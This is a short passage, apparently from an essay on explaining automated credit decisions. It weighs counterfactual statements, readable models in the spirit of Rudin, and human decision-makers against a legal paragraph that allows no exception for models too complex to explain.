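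The lender could add more statements of this kind until they covered everything relevant to her case. This is easy with two inputs, but with a thousand inputs that affect one another, the list would become as hard to follow as the formula. The lender could then follow Rudin's advice and use a readable model instead, perhaps with little loss of accuracy. It could also let an employee decide on grounds the employee can state. This would solve the problem only if the employee did more than repeat the network's score, because the phone company's refusal also rested on an automated score from somebody else. Paragraph 66 contains no exception for models that are too complex to explain, so a lender that can do none of these things may have to stop using the network for such decisions.
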